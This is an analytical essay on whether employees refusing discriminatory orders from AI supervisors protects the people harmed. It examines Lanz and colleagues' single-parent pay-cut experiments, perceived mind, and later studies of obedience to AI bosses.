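# Human refusal of unethical orders from AI supervisors: does it work as a safeguard?

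## AI supervisors, and how a refusal could stop a harmful order

An AI supervisor is software that gives a worker instructions and has some power over that worker's evaluation, pay, shifts or job. Suppose a company in financial trouble has put one in charge of its personnel department. The software tells a human resources officer to cut an assistant's salary by $4,000, while her colleagues lose $1,000, on the grounds that she is a single parent and will probably take more sick days. The officer can enter the cut in the payroll or refuse. If he refuses, the assistant may keep her money, but he may get a worse evaluation because the same software evaluates him.

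When a human manager gives an order like this, a subordinate may refuse. Researchers have mostly studied whether people still refuse when the order comes from an AI. They know much less about whether refusing helps the assistant.

### Directives, advice and automated decisions

The effect of a refusal depends largely on whether the $4,000 on the officer's screen is a directive, advice or an automated decision. It is a directive if the sender has authority over him and he can be penalized for ignoring it. It is advice if he may ignore it without penalty. It is an automated decision if the software changes the salary on its own and he only sees a notice on the screen. In that case no one can refuse, and he can complain only after the cut has gone through.

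Even if a vendor describes an AI tool as giving recommendations, the tool becomes a supervisor once the company starts marking staff down for overruling it. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran six workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined offices where software copies of managers stand in for them. One manager wanted every copy to carry a visible rank, so that staff would know whether they had to act on its commands.

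It is also philosophically unclear whether software can have authority over anyone. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, consider the view that authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. On that view, an AI boss is like a small child who orders her older siblings about. They may play along, but they have no obligation to obey. Earp and colleagues leave the question open, and add that people may come to defer to a system anyway if it keeps proving competent, which would give it informal authority.

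Whether the software has genuine authority makes little difference to the officer. The company has tied the software to his evaluation, so he can be penalized for disobeying it, and its instructions work as orders. Even genuine authority would not oblige him to obey this order, since Earp and colleagues note that people often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal or unethical commands.

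### Where people already work under such software

The available surveys cover algorithmic management, a broader category than AI supervisors. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as the use of software, with or without AI, to fully or partly automate tasks traditionally done by human managers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

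Those numbers are high partly because the definition is broad, as the OECD points out. A firm counts even if it only uses a program to draw up the shift rota. The tools that most resemble a boss are rarer. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% that used it to reward good performance.

Algorithms also manage workers outside delivery apps. *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes algorithms as increasingly coordinating work in traditional workplaces. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic management included automated task allocation and performance evaluation, and that working conditions were generally worse where firms combined every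 kind of monitoring and automated management. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports in its article *Algorithmic control* (2026) that online platforms also use such systems to control remote staff, from software developers to teachers.

AI systems that do more of a boss's job are only starting to appear. Some executives have released avatars of themselves, and an AI manager has run a shop with human staff in San Francisco. Most instructions from existing tools concern the worker's own shift or task. The pay-cut order, by contrast, harms someone other than the worker who receives it, and refusal could act as a safeguard against orders of that kind.

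### The four conditions

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from the research group Forethought, argues that public accountability depends partly on officials and soldiers who "refuse or slow-roll" clearly unlawful or undemocratic orders. Its example is South Korea in 2024, where various military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. The article says this probably prevented something worse. A note extends the point to companies, whose leaders have also had to work through large numbers of people, but it treats government as the more serious case because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate violence.

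Forethought is worried about machines taking the place of subordinates. In the pay-cut case a machine has taken the place of the boss, and the subordinate is still a man who can say no. So the safeguard survives in principle. For it to protect the assistant, four things all have to be true:

1. The order needs a person to carry it out.
2. That person sees that it is wrong.
3. That person declines.
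4. The refusal holds, because nobody punishes it away or bypasses it.

A company can remove the need for a person by connecting the software to the payroll. It may do so only to save time, rather than to prevent anyone from refusing. This matters because machines often carry out fully dishonest instructions more readily than humans do, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. To prevent this, one worker in the workshops wanted a rule requiring a human to review every decision about firing, recruiting or promoting.

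In the example, the officer can easily see that the order is wrong because the software states its reason. A real system might show only a name, a figure and a low score for "predicted availability", and the officer would have to work out that the score stands in for having a child. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers whose firms used these tools said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the people under those managers presumably see less of it.

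An officer who knows an order is wrong may still enter the figure because he needs the job. He may also feel that the decision, and the blame, belong to whoever installed the software. That feeling is easier to accept in a workplace where nobody knows who is accountable for a wrong decision. Unclear accountability was the most common concern in the OECD survey, at 28%.

Even a firm refusal can fail to stop a harmful order, because the software can send the same task to another worker within a second, or the company can dismiss the person who refused and hire someone more compliant. Both managers and workers in Hu and colleagues' workshops expected that people who refused would be "filtered out and replaced by workers more willing to comply." One worker thought people with scarce skills could refuse without being replaced. These are guesses about workplaces that mostly do not exist yet, so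 they are better evidence of what people fear than of what employers do.

An experiment that counts how many people refused therefore measures only part of the protection. If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, all four hold 41% of the time (0.8^4).

### Ways of refusing

Refusal covers declining an order openly or silently, in whole or in part. The officer can refuse in several ways, and some help the assistant much more than others.

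He can refuse openly by telling the software or the humans above it that he will not enter the cut. This exposes him to punishment, but it also lets his colleagues join the refusal and creates a record of his objection.

If he complies only partially, he enters $2,000 instead of $4,000 and feels that he has reduced the harm. An experimenter could fairly score this as resistance, since he moved only part of the way to the figure he received. But the assistant still loses twice as much as her colleagues because she has a child.

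Quiet non-compliance means that he leaves the task undone, or enters the $1,000 that everyone else is losing and tells nobody. This can protect her completely as long as nobody checks, but software that hands out tasks can often check. Three quarters of the online platform workers in Eurofound's survey reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Silence also leaves the fault in place, so the software may issue the same order about another single parent next month.

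Reporting the order, for instance to a regulator or a union, is separate from refusing it. The officer might obey by entering the cut, then report it the next day. This could help the assistant more than a refusal that the company quietly works around, because someone with power over the company might reverse the cut and look for others like it. One worker in the workshops imagined a union or another third party organising collective appeals against AI decisions.

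Finally, he can quit rather than carry out the order. The assistant's salary then depends on what his successor does, so quitting stops the order only if the company cannot easily replace him.

### Five workers and one order

Whether individual refusals stop a harmful order depends a good deal on how many people it takes to carry out the order. For example, five workers might each refuse with probability 0.5, independently of one another.

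Suppose first that all five workers must sign the order, so one refusal is enough to stop it. All five comply with probability 0.5^5, so the workers block the order with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%.

If instead any one of the five workers can carry out the order, and the software offers it to each in turn until somebody accepts, the order is blocked only if all five refuse. Each worker is as likely to refuse as before, but the probability of blocking the order is now 0.5^5, or 3%.

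If *n* workers each refuse with probability *p*, the probability that they block an order is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* when the order needs all of them, and *p*^*n* when any one of them could carry it out. Greater willingness to refuse makes up for little of this difference. Five workers who each refuse 20% of the time have a 67% chance of stopping an order that needs all of them, while five who each refuse 90% of the time have only a 59% chance of stopping an order that any one of them could carry out. The pay cut is the second, less protected kind of order, because one clerk with access to the payroll can carry it out.

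Treating the workers' decisions as independent is a simplification. They read the same screen, fear the same evaluation and talk to each other, so whatever influences one of them tends to influence the rest. Suppose that half the time something has made everyone more determined and each refuses with probability 0.9, while the other half of the time a rumour about a sacked colleague has lowered that probability to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the workers now block the order that needs all five of them only 70% of the time, and the order that any one of them could carry out 30% of the time. If they always made the same choice, both figures would be 50%.

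The employer's response also affects whether refusals can stop the order. If the company keeps replacing workers who refuse until all five positions are filled by people who comply, the order no longer depends on the original five workers, but on whether the company can hire any five people willing to carry it out.

### Why people might obey a machine less, or more

Whether the officer refuses may depend on how much of a mind he thinks the software has. Psychologists use the term "perceived mind" for how much agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling and empathy) people attribute to something. People generally attribute less mind to software than to humans, which could make its orders easier to dismiss.

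Anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in non-human things, could narrow the difference. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, distinguish a person's general tendency to do this from the machine's design. The company has little control over the officer's tendency, but it can change the design at any time by giving the software a name or a human voice.

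AI aversion is the tendency to give a machine's input less weight than the same input from a person, often because the machine seems too mechanical to consider somebody's circumstances. AI appreciation is the tendency to give it more weight, often because software seems consistent and free of prejudice. If aversion dominates, the officer will be less likely to obey the pay cut order from software than from a human manager. If appreciation dominates, he will be more likely to obey it, and he may not notice the discrimination because he doesn't expect software to discriminate.

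Experiments with this kind of pay-cut order suggest aversion, though people still moved part of the way towards the machine's figure. But aversion is a poor substitute for conscience, because an officer who discounts whatever the software sends him would be just as slow to act on an instruction to give the assistant her money back.

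## Experiments in which a supervisor orders a pay cut for a single parent

The pay-cut order is based on a news report that managers at the clothing chain H&M had proposed laying off hundreds of mothers, including single mothers, because their working hours might be inflexible. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) adapted this to test whether people would follow such an instruction more or less readily from software than from a human. They made no prediction, because research on AI aversion suggested people would follow it less readily from software, while research on AI appreciation suggested the opposite.

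The four online experiments included 1,701 people in all. Studies 2 and 3 varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have. Studies 1 and 4 compared a human supervisor with an AI, and in both, people followed the AI less.

### The order in an imagined office

Study 1 was a vignette experiment, in which participants read about a situation and said what they would do. Lanz and colleagues recruited 502 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 491 after dropping those who failed an attention check. Each earned $1 for playing a human resources (HR) officer at a company in financial trouble. An organisation chart showed the officer one level below a supervisor. The supervisor, assigned at random, was either Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, or CompNet, an AI program that various companies supposedly used for calculations, estimates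 and personnel decisions.

Participants read that the supervisor decided their performance evaluation, promotions and raises, and that evaluations depended heavily on meeting goals such as cutting costs. This made the instruction a directive, because an officer who ignored it could get a poor evaluation or miss a promotion or raise. These consequences were imaginary, though, and a participant who defied CompNet still earned the dollar.

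The employee was Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old personal assistant and single parent of a two-year-old, on a salary of $38,500. Participants learned nothing about the quality of Jamie's work, so they could not justify a cut by poor performance. They first recommended their own pay cut of between $0 and $5,000. The supervisor then wrote that Jamie, as a single parent, would probably have more absent and sick days than the average employee, and should therefore take a larger cut than other people. The supervisor wrote that the cut should be $4,151, which is almost 11% of Jamie's salary. Participants then gave a final recommendation.

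The experiment's design meets two of the four conditions for a safeguard. The order needs a person to carry it out, and the supervisor states the discriminatory reason openly, so most people could presumably see what was wrong with it. The experiment measures how far participants complied anyway. It doesn't measure whether a refusal would hold, because the story ends with the final recommendation, before anyone could punish the officer or give the task to someone else.

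### Measuring adherence

Lanz and colleagues did not ask people whether they obeyed. They calculated how far each person moved towards the supervisor's figure:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (supervisor's figure − first choice)

An officer who first chooses a $1,000 cut is $3,151 below the supervisor's figure of $4,151. His adherence is 0 if he stays at $1,000 and 1 if he goes all the way to $4,151. Average adherence was 0.31 under the human supervisor and 0.24 under the AI, CompNet. For this officer, those averages mean final cuts of about $1,977 (1,000 + 0.31 × 3,151) and $1,756. Jamie therefore loses about $221 less when the order comes from CompNet, but still about $756 more than the officer first chose.

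The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. Cohen's *d* was 0.24, so the two averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. If adherence followed a bell curve, a random participant with the human boss would have obeyed more than a random participant with the AI boss about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the supervisor made no difference. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.12, so the true gap could be almost zero or nearly twice what Lanz and colleagues observed.

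The AI supervisor's order moved participants' decisions about three quarters as far as the human supervisor's did, which is weaker obedience rather than refusal.

Adherence measures the supervisor's influence on an officer's decision rather than the harm to Jamie. Suppose one officer proposes a $4,000 cut and then ignores the supervisor. His adherence is 0, but Jamie loses $4,000. A second officer first proposes no cut, then gives in a little and ends at $1,287. Her adherence is 0.31, though Jamie loses far less. A third officer who starts at $4,500 and comes down to $4,151 has full adherence, a score of 1, even though the change saves Jamie $349. Such cases may have been rare, but they are a reason not to treat low average adherence as a measure of how well Jamie is protected.

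### The order with money at stake

People may say they would resist an order in an imaginary office and then follow it when the situation seems real. Study 4 was meant to address this problem. Lanz and colleagues pre-registered it, filing their plan before they collected the data. They recruited 348 people on the same website and analysed 320. They excluded 26 people who failed attention checks and two who had chosen exactly the supervisor's figure before seeing it, because the formula would then divide by zero.

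Each participant waited in an online room with a partner and could chat with them for 11 seconds, long enough to see that the partner was a real person. The participant's task was to recommend a bonus between 0 and 100 cents for the partner, who would soon have one minute to move as many on-screen sliders as possible to a set position. The supervisor was again either Alex Davie, now a survey instructor with a photograph, or CompNet, which appeared as spinning circles. The supervisor told participants by chat that the average bonus was 50 cents and that money given to one partner would not be available to other participants.

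The participant then saw a profile of the partner, which Lanz and colleagues had made up and showed to every participant. It described a 28-year-old unemployed single parent whose youngest child was under three. After the participant recommended a bonus, the supervisor replied that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted, predicted low performance and gave a figure of 8 cents. The participant then made a final recommendation. Afterwards, Lanz and colleagues told everyone about the deception and paid them all the same 20-cent bonus.

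Adherence was 0.40 under the human supervisor and 0.29 under the AI, again a small but statistically significant difference (*d* = 0.29, p = 0.011). Obeying here meant lowering the bonus, so a participant who first recommended 50 cents would lower it to about 33 cents at an adherence of 0.40 and to about 38 cents at 0.29.

In their discussion, Lanz and colleagues report that recommended bonuses fell by 29% after the AI's message and by 37% after the human's. A percentage fall divides the change by the first bonus, while adherence divides it by the distance between the first bonus and 8 cents. Somebody who drops from 50 cents to 8 has an adherence of 1 but a fall of 84%, and somebody who drops from 50 to 38 has an adherence of 0.29 but a fall of 24%. Because people started from different bonuses, the average of one measure can't be converted into the average of the other, and it means little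 that adherence to the AI was also 0.29. They also describe the 37% as adherence, although their results section gives adherence to the human as 0.40.

A strength of the design is that participants believed a real person would lose money. But it also gave them a financial reason to move towards the supervisor's figure, because they could earn up to 20 cents more if the bonus they recommended matched how well the partner actually did. Someone who thought the supervisor had relevant experience or data might treat the order as information about the partner's performance and lower the bonus to earn the extra money, without feeling any duty to obey.

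The supervisor also had less power than in the imagined office. Alex and CompNet ran the session but had no control over anyone's evaluation, promotion or pay. Some participants may still have worried about displeasing them, because Mechanical Turk records how often employers accept a worker's output. Lanz and colleagues admitted only people with an acceptance rate of at least 95%, so participants had a good record to lose.

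The supervisor in Study 1 had power over a career that was only imaginary. Study 4 used real money, but its supervisor hardly counted as a boss. The gap had the same direction and a similar size in both studies, which is decent evidence that it does not depend on either design. Participants in neither study risked losing a real job, as an HR officer might.

### Who obeyed the AI less

The averages could hide large differences between people, including some who may obey software more than they obey humans. These people are hard to identify because each participant had only one supervisor. We don't know, for example, whether someone who refused CompNet, the AI supervisor, would also have refused Alex Davie, the human one.

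Lanz and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that fills this gap by comparing people who resemble each other. It works like this:

1. The researchers divide the participants into a training set, from which the algorithm learns, and a test set, for which it makes predictions.
2. The algorithm searches for a question that splits the training set usefully, such as whether someone has more than 15 years of work experience. A useful question puts similar people in the same group and makes the groups differ as much as possible. The algorithm then splits each group again, until it has a tree that ends in many small groups, called leaves.
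3. Within each leaf, some people had the AI and some had the human. The algorithm subtracts the average adherence under the human from the average under the AI. If these were 0.35 and 0.20, the estimated effect for that kind of person would be −0.15.
4. A single tree can reflect accidents in the data, so the algorithm grows 2,000 of them and averages their estimates.

This gives each participant a predicted effect based on people with similar characteristics. Lanz and colleagues began with 11 characteristics, kept the six the algorithm used most, and reran it with only those.

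The average predicted effect was −0.08, close to the gap in the raw data. For 90.2% of participants, the forest predicted less obedience to the AI than to the human. Individual predictions ranged from −0.27 to +0.04, so some participants were predicted to obey both supervisors about equally, but none were predicted to obey the AI much more than the human.

The forest also gives each characteristic an "importance", which is the share of all splits that used it. To find whether higher values of a characteristic went with larger or smaller effects, Lanz and colleagues divided participants at its median and compared the predicted effects in the two halves.

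| Characteristic | Importance | Who showed the larger drop under the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance without dissent | 0.37 | People who generally obey leaders completely |
| Work experience | 0.21 | People with more of it |
| Age | 0.12 | Older people |
| AI readiness | 0.11 | People who expect AI to do good |
| Years spent working for supervisors | 0.10 | People with more of them |
| Negative reciprocity beliefs (expecting harm to be returned) | 0.09 | No significant difference |

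An importance of 0.37 means that 37% of the forest's splits used the questionnaire score for compliance without dissent, not that this score explains 37% of the gap between supervisors.

Lanz and colleagues found a larger drop among people who scored high in compliance without dissent. One sentence in their discussion states the opposite, that people lower in this trait were more reluctant to accept the AI's instructions. That sentence is probably a slip, because it contradicts the results section and other sentences in the discussion.

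However, people whose obedience drops more under an AI may still obey it more than others do. In an invented example with two equally large groups, people who usually obey have an adherence of 0.42 under a human and 0.28 under an AI, while people who usually think for themselves have an adherence of 0.20 under both. The combined averages are 0.31 for the human and 0.24 for the AI, exactly as in Study 1. The obedient group accounts for the whole drop, but it still follows the AI more than the independent group does. A company that wanted its discriminatory orders carried out would therefore do better to hire from the obedient group, whether the supervisor was a human or an AI.

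Lanz and colleagues offer some plausible explanations, which the experiment did not test. Obedient employees may be loyal to a particular human boss, or may assume that a human boss has talked to Jamie and learned something relevant. People who are optimistic about AI may feel let down when it discriminates, and react more strongly. Older people are often more averse to new technology.

I would not build much on the individual differences, and Lanz and colleagues themselves call these findings tentative.

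Participants answered the personality questions after they had obeyed or resisted, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just done. Age, work experience and years under supervisors rise together, so the forest could easily use one as a proxy for another. The comparison of the two halves uses effects that the algorithm predicted from these same characteristics, so it shows how the forest sorted people. A new experiment would have to confirm that real people differ in the same way.

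### How many people refused

The third condition for a safeguard is that the person declines. An average adherence of 0.24 does not show how many people declined. Lanz and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.29 for the AI group, but this narrows the possibilities only slightly.

An average of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.29 would result if 59% of officers didn't move at all and the other 41% moved 59% of the way to the supervisor's figure, which would mean that most refused. They would also result if 80% moved about a tenth of the way and 20% moved 82% of the way, which would mean that nobody refused.

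If 59% of officers refuse, Jamie has a better than even chance of getting one who ignores the order. If none refuse, Jamie is certain to lose some pay for being a parent, and has a one in five chance of losing most of the amount the supervisor asked for. Even a 59% refusal rate would give little protection if the software could pass the task to the next officer after each refusal.

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting decisions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, for example, separates people who stayed honest after an instruction to cheat from those who cheated partly or fully. A similar count for the pay-cut order would show how many officers left their first figure unchanged, how many moved part of the way and how many entered the full $4,151.

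### Missing comparisons

Neither experiment had a group that received no instruction. People sometimes change their minds just because they are asked again, and their estimates tend to shift towards a number they see on a screen, even an irrelevant one (anchoring). Suppose that officers in Study 1 would have moved 0.10 of the way to $4,151 for these reasons alone. The instruction would then account for 0.14 under the AI and 0.21 under the human, and the gap would still be 0.07. The lack of such a group therefore makes it hard to say how obedient people were, but it has less effect on the claim that they were less obedient to the AI.

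Every supervisor in these experiments gave an unethical instruction, so people's lower adherence to the AI supervisor could reflect moral resistance or a general tendency to follow machines less. The second explanation is plausible, since Xu and colleagues found that people also follow an AI supervisor less when it recommends moral behaviour. If that tendency is the whole explanation, it protects Jamie only until the officer comes to trust CompNet.

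Participants may also have assumed that Alex Davie knew things CompNet did not. Lanz and colleagues raise the possibility that a human boss might have spoken with Jamie and have an unstated reason for the cut, while nobody would imagine a program talking informally with staff. If so, participants were more willing to believe that the human wasn't just discriminating, rather than more willing to discriminate for a human. Participants' written explanations would not necessarily reveal this assumption, because people may not notice that they are making it.

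The participants were online workers, not HR officers, and it is unclear in which direction this biases the results. HR officers are more likely to know that the order may be illegal, which should make them refuse more often, but they also have a salary, colleagues and perhaps a mortgage, which should make them refuse less often. The experiments also involved only a single instruction, whereas an employee receives instructions from the same supervisor every day and may get used to them.

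The AI is the most dated part of the experiments. Participants in Study 1 read a short description of CompNet and a message in its name, but never used a working system. The experiments were run before the paper appeared online in March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old. Since then, many people have become used to asking software what to do and acting on the answer. This could have made them less reluctant to take orders from it, or more reluctant because they have seen chatbots make mistakes.

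### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the pay-cut experiments in 2025 or 2026. The nearest test of whether people still obey machines less is *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026). In December 2025, 977 Americans saw a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep what was left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

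Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half read that another user of the recruitment website had. Suri and colleagues expected more people to follow the human's rule, but 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's. Their statistical test rules out a gap larger than 6.7 percentage points. The gap in Study 1 of the pay-cut experiments would be 11 or 12 points if translated very roughly to a yes-or-no decision like this one.

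The coin experiment in late 2025 did not show as large a general reluctance to obey machines as Lanz and colleagues found, but their result could still be right. People may object to a machine's instructions mainly when someone else gets hurt, as Jamie does in the pay-cut experiment. Nobody gets hurt in the coin experiment. Alex Davie was also a senior specialist, whose rank might have made people more willing to obey him, while the human in the coin experiment was an anonymous equal. A third possibility is that the gap has closed because people have become used to AI since 2023. Repeating the pay-cut order with a current system could separate these explanations.

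Suri and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the rule if they knew how others felt about breaking it. When at most a fifth of others disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 44% said they would follow it. When more than four fifths disapproved, 74% said they would. The pattern was similar for the human's rule. If workers treat harmful orders in the same way, an officer's refusal depends partly on what he thinks his colleagues would say about it, and a company in which everyone obeys the software will tend to stay that way. However, the rule in this study was about disappearing coins, and following it raises no moral question, so the result is only weak evidence about harmful orders.

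Researchers can now run a better version of the pay-cut experiment. Becker, de Jong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* that scenario studies have low external validity, meaning that their results may not carry over to real situations. The team includes Briker, who ran the pay-cut experiments with Lanz and Gerpott. They built a tool that lets researchers put a working chatbot in the role of a boss, and tried it on 172 people who had seven minutes to write a social media post. An AI leader called Charlie guided them by chat and graded the result, and the grade set their pay, from nothing to 50 cents.

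The Charlie experiment compared a charismatic Charlie, which used devices such as metaphors and contrasts, with a neutral one. It had no human leader for comparison, and Charlie gave no unethical orders. People exchanged only a few messages with Charlie, but those who worked for the charismatic version were more satisfied with their leader and wrote better posts, according to a human judge who did not know which version they had worked for. If style can affect honest work within minutes, it might also affect how people respond to a dishonest instruction, and the flat message from CompNet may understate how persuasive a current AI boss could be. *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) outlines three experiments on compliance with AI leaders that communicate by text or as avatars. Two of the experiments include a human leader.

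In the pay-cut experiments, the officer could set the slider wherever he liked. Real software may offer him only a button to approve the cut, or require a written justification for changing it. *It's not my responsibility*, an article in the same journal as the experiments, links working with algorithms that restrict people's autonomy to more unethical behaviour and to shifting responsibility onto someone or something else. If that applies to pay cuts, the officer's freedom to choose any figure may have made him more resistant than he would be at work.

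The employee might also react less strongly. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and reduced wages by 40%, but the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a muted emotional response to evaluation by a machine. The result does not contradict the pay-cut experiments, because these workers lost their own pay and were not ordered to cut anyone else's. But an employee who calmly accepts a low rating from software is less likely to complain, and a complaint might have prompted somebody to review the order after the officer had obeyed it.

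### Training staff to resist

Lanz and colleagues note that if people obey unethical orders less when they come from an AI, a company could reduce wrongdoing by replacing human managers with software. They do not recommend this, because participants still followed the AI to a considerable extent.

Another reason for caution is that an AI supervisor could instruct an unlimited number of employees at great speed, as Lanz and colleagues point out. If it had three quarters of a human manager's influence, it would need to issue only about a third more harmful orders to do the same total damage. Software that has learned a bias against parents can also apply it to every parent the company employs.

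They instead recommend that organisations teach employees, for example in workshops, that a supervisor's instructions may be biased, so that staff can correct for any bias. They think such training is especially necessary with AI, because people often assume it is fair and overlook discrimination in its training data.

None of the four experiments included a trained group, so the advice to train people is a reasonable guess. Training would probably help most where the software shows only a score, since the officer then has to know what to look for. In Study 1 the supervisor said openly that Jamie should lose more money for being a single parent, and people on average still moved towards its figure. Many of them presumably saw the problem without training but needed to be able to enter a lower figure without risking their evaluation. A company can grant that only if the supervisor does not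 evaluate such refusals.

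## Whether a supervisor that seems to have a mind is obeyed more

People in the pay-cut experiments followed CompNet, the AI supervisor, less than they followed Alex Davie, the human one. How long that reluctance lasts depends on its cause. If people are reluctant because CompNet seems mindless, a company could weaken that reluctance by giving its software a warm voice and describing it as caring.

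Bigman and Gray (2018) argue in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* that people often think morality requires a full human mind, "one that can both think and feel", so a machine that seems to lack one may seem unfit to make moral decisions. Lanz and colleagues adapted a 12-item questionnaire from Bigman and Gray's work to measure how much mind participants saw in the supervisor.

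### The written answers in Study 1

After choosing the final pay cut, participants in Study 1 wrote a few sentences about how they had decided and what part the supervisor had played. They also filled in questionnaires on four possible explanations for obedience: how much of a mind they thought the supervisor had, whether it seemed prejudiced, how much they and the supervisor would affect each other in future, and whether it might take revenge if they ignored it.

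Lanz and colleagues used the language model BERT to turn each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained a statistical model to predict each questionnaire score from those numbers. Predicted and actual scores correlated most strongly for perceived mind, at 0.28, so Lanz and colleagues chose it as the most likely explanation.

A correlation of 0.28 means that the predictions account for about 8% of the variation in the scores, and even that may only reflect which supervisor each person had. People gave CompNet much lower mind ratings than Alex, and someone who writes "the program only looked at costs" clearly had CompNet. The written answers could therefore predict the ratings even if nobody had thought about minds when setting the pay cut.

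Lanz and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the supervisor's effect on adherence ran through perceived mind. Participants rated CompNet 1.80 points lower than Alex on perceived mind, and each extra point of perceived mind went with 0.09 more adherence. Lanz and colleagues estimated that lower perceived mind reduced adherence to the AI by 0.14.

However, the total gap between the two supervisors was only 0.07. For the numbers to add up, something else must have raised adherence to the AI by about 0.07. Taken literally, this means people would obey an AI more than a human if both seemed to have the same amount of mind.

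The analysis can't show that perceived mind causes obedience, because participants gave their mind ratings, like their personality answers, after the decision. Someone who had just cut Jamie's pay on CompNet's orders might have credited CompNet with some thought in order to feel better about it. Lanz and colleagues treat the result as exploratory for similar reasons. To test for a causal effect, they varied how much mind the supervisor seemed to have in two pre-registered experiments.

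### Changing how much mind the supervisor seems to have

The 443 participants in Study 2 received the same pay-cut order, but as a voice message. One group's supervisor was the human Alex Davie. Another group's supervisor was an AI, also called Alex Davie, with high computing power, the ability to experience emotions and a human-like voice. The remaining participants were supervised by CompNet, which had low computing power, no emotions and a robotic voice.

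Study 3, with 447 participants, varied the human supervisor instead. One group had an Alex who was known for compassion and empathy and was very good at planning ahead and thinking things through. A second group had an Alex who had difficulty feeling compassion and empathy and was limited at planning and thinking. A third group had CompNet.

| Study | Supervisor | Perceived mind | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
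| 2 | Human | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | AI with emotions and a human-like voice | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| 2 | AI without emotions, robotic voice | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Human with strong empathy and planning | 5.06 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Human with weak empathy and planning | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| 3 | AI with a robotic voice | 2.66 | 0.27 |

People obeyed the human supervisor, Alex, much more when he was described as empathetic. An officer who first chose a $1,000 cut would end at about $2,323 under the empathetic Alex and $1,819 under the unempathetic one. People obeyed the unempathetic Alex no more than they obeyed CompNet, even though they thought he had more of a mind.

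The descriptions led participants to believe that the AI called Alex had more of a mind than CompNet, but they obeyed both equally. They obeyed the AI called Alex less than the human Alex, even though both had the same name and a human-like voice. Knowing that the supervisor was a computer seems to have mattered more than how human it sounded.

Study 1 suggested that each additional point of perceived mind raised adherence by 0.09, so the 0.82-point difference between the two AIs should have produced a gap in adherence of about 0.07. If the true gap were that large, an experiment of this size would find no gap, or one in the opposite direction, only about one time in 40. But it could easily have missed a gap of 0.03.

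Experiments by Lanz and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that perceived mind is a key explanation for people's reluctance to obey an AI. People obeyed a human boss less when the boss was made to seem to have less of a mind, but making an AI seem to have more of one did not increase obedience. Only the second result bears directly on why people resist software.

Perceived mind could still explain obedience if it makes no difference until a supervisor seems to have roughly as much of it as an ordinary person. The four supervisors with the lowest mind ratings, from 2.47 to 3.60, all had an adherence of 0.26 or 0.27, and only the humans rated 4.37 and 5.06 had higher adherence. Study 2 did not test this for software, because its most human-like AI was rated only 3.29. But the evidence for such a threshold is six averages from two experiments, and it is easy to find a pattern in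 so few numbers after seeing them.

Lanz and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of a mind from a human supervisor than from an AI one. The unempathetic human Alex would then have fallen short of that expectation even though he seemed to have more of a mind than CompNet, which could explain why people resisted him. It doesn't explain why the AI called Alex, which should have come closer to meeting the lower expectation for machines, was obeyed no more than CompNet.

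### Competence and hidden knowledge

The unempathetic Alex was also bad at planning ahead and thinking things through. An officer who doubted Alex's competence might ignore Alex on any question about salaries, ethical or not. The drop from 0.42 to 0.26 could therefore reflect less trust in Alex's judgment rather than the officer's views about what Alex can feel.

Competence alone explains Study 2 less well. The AI called Alex had more computing power than CompNet, but people did not follow it any more than they followed CompNet. They may have reasonably assumed that more computing power does not make a program a better judge of how much Jamie should earn.

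Empathy could also have worked indirectly. People may more readily assume that a compassionate boss has a good, unstated reason for the cut, while the same order from a boss who lacks compassion looks callous. Assumptions about unstated knowledge may have favoured the human over CompNet, and they could also explain the difference between the two humans.

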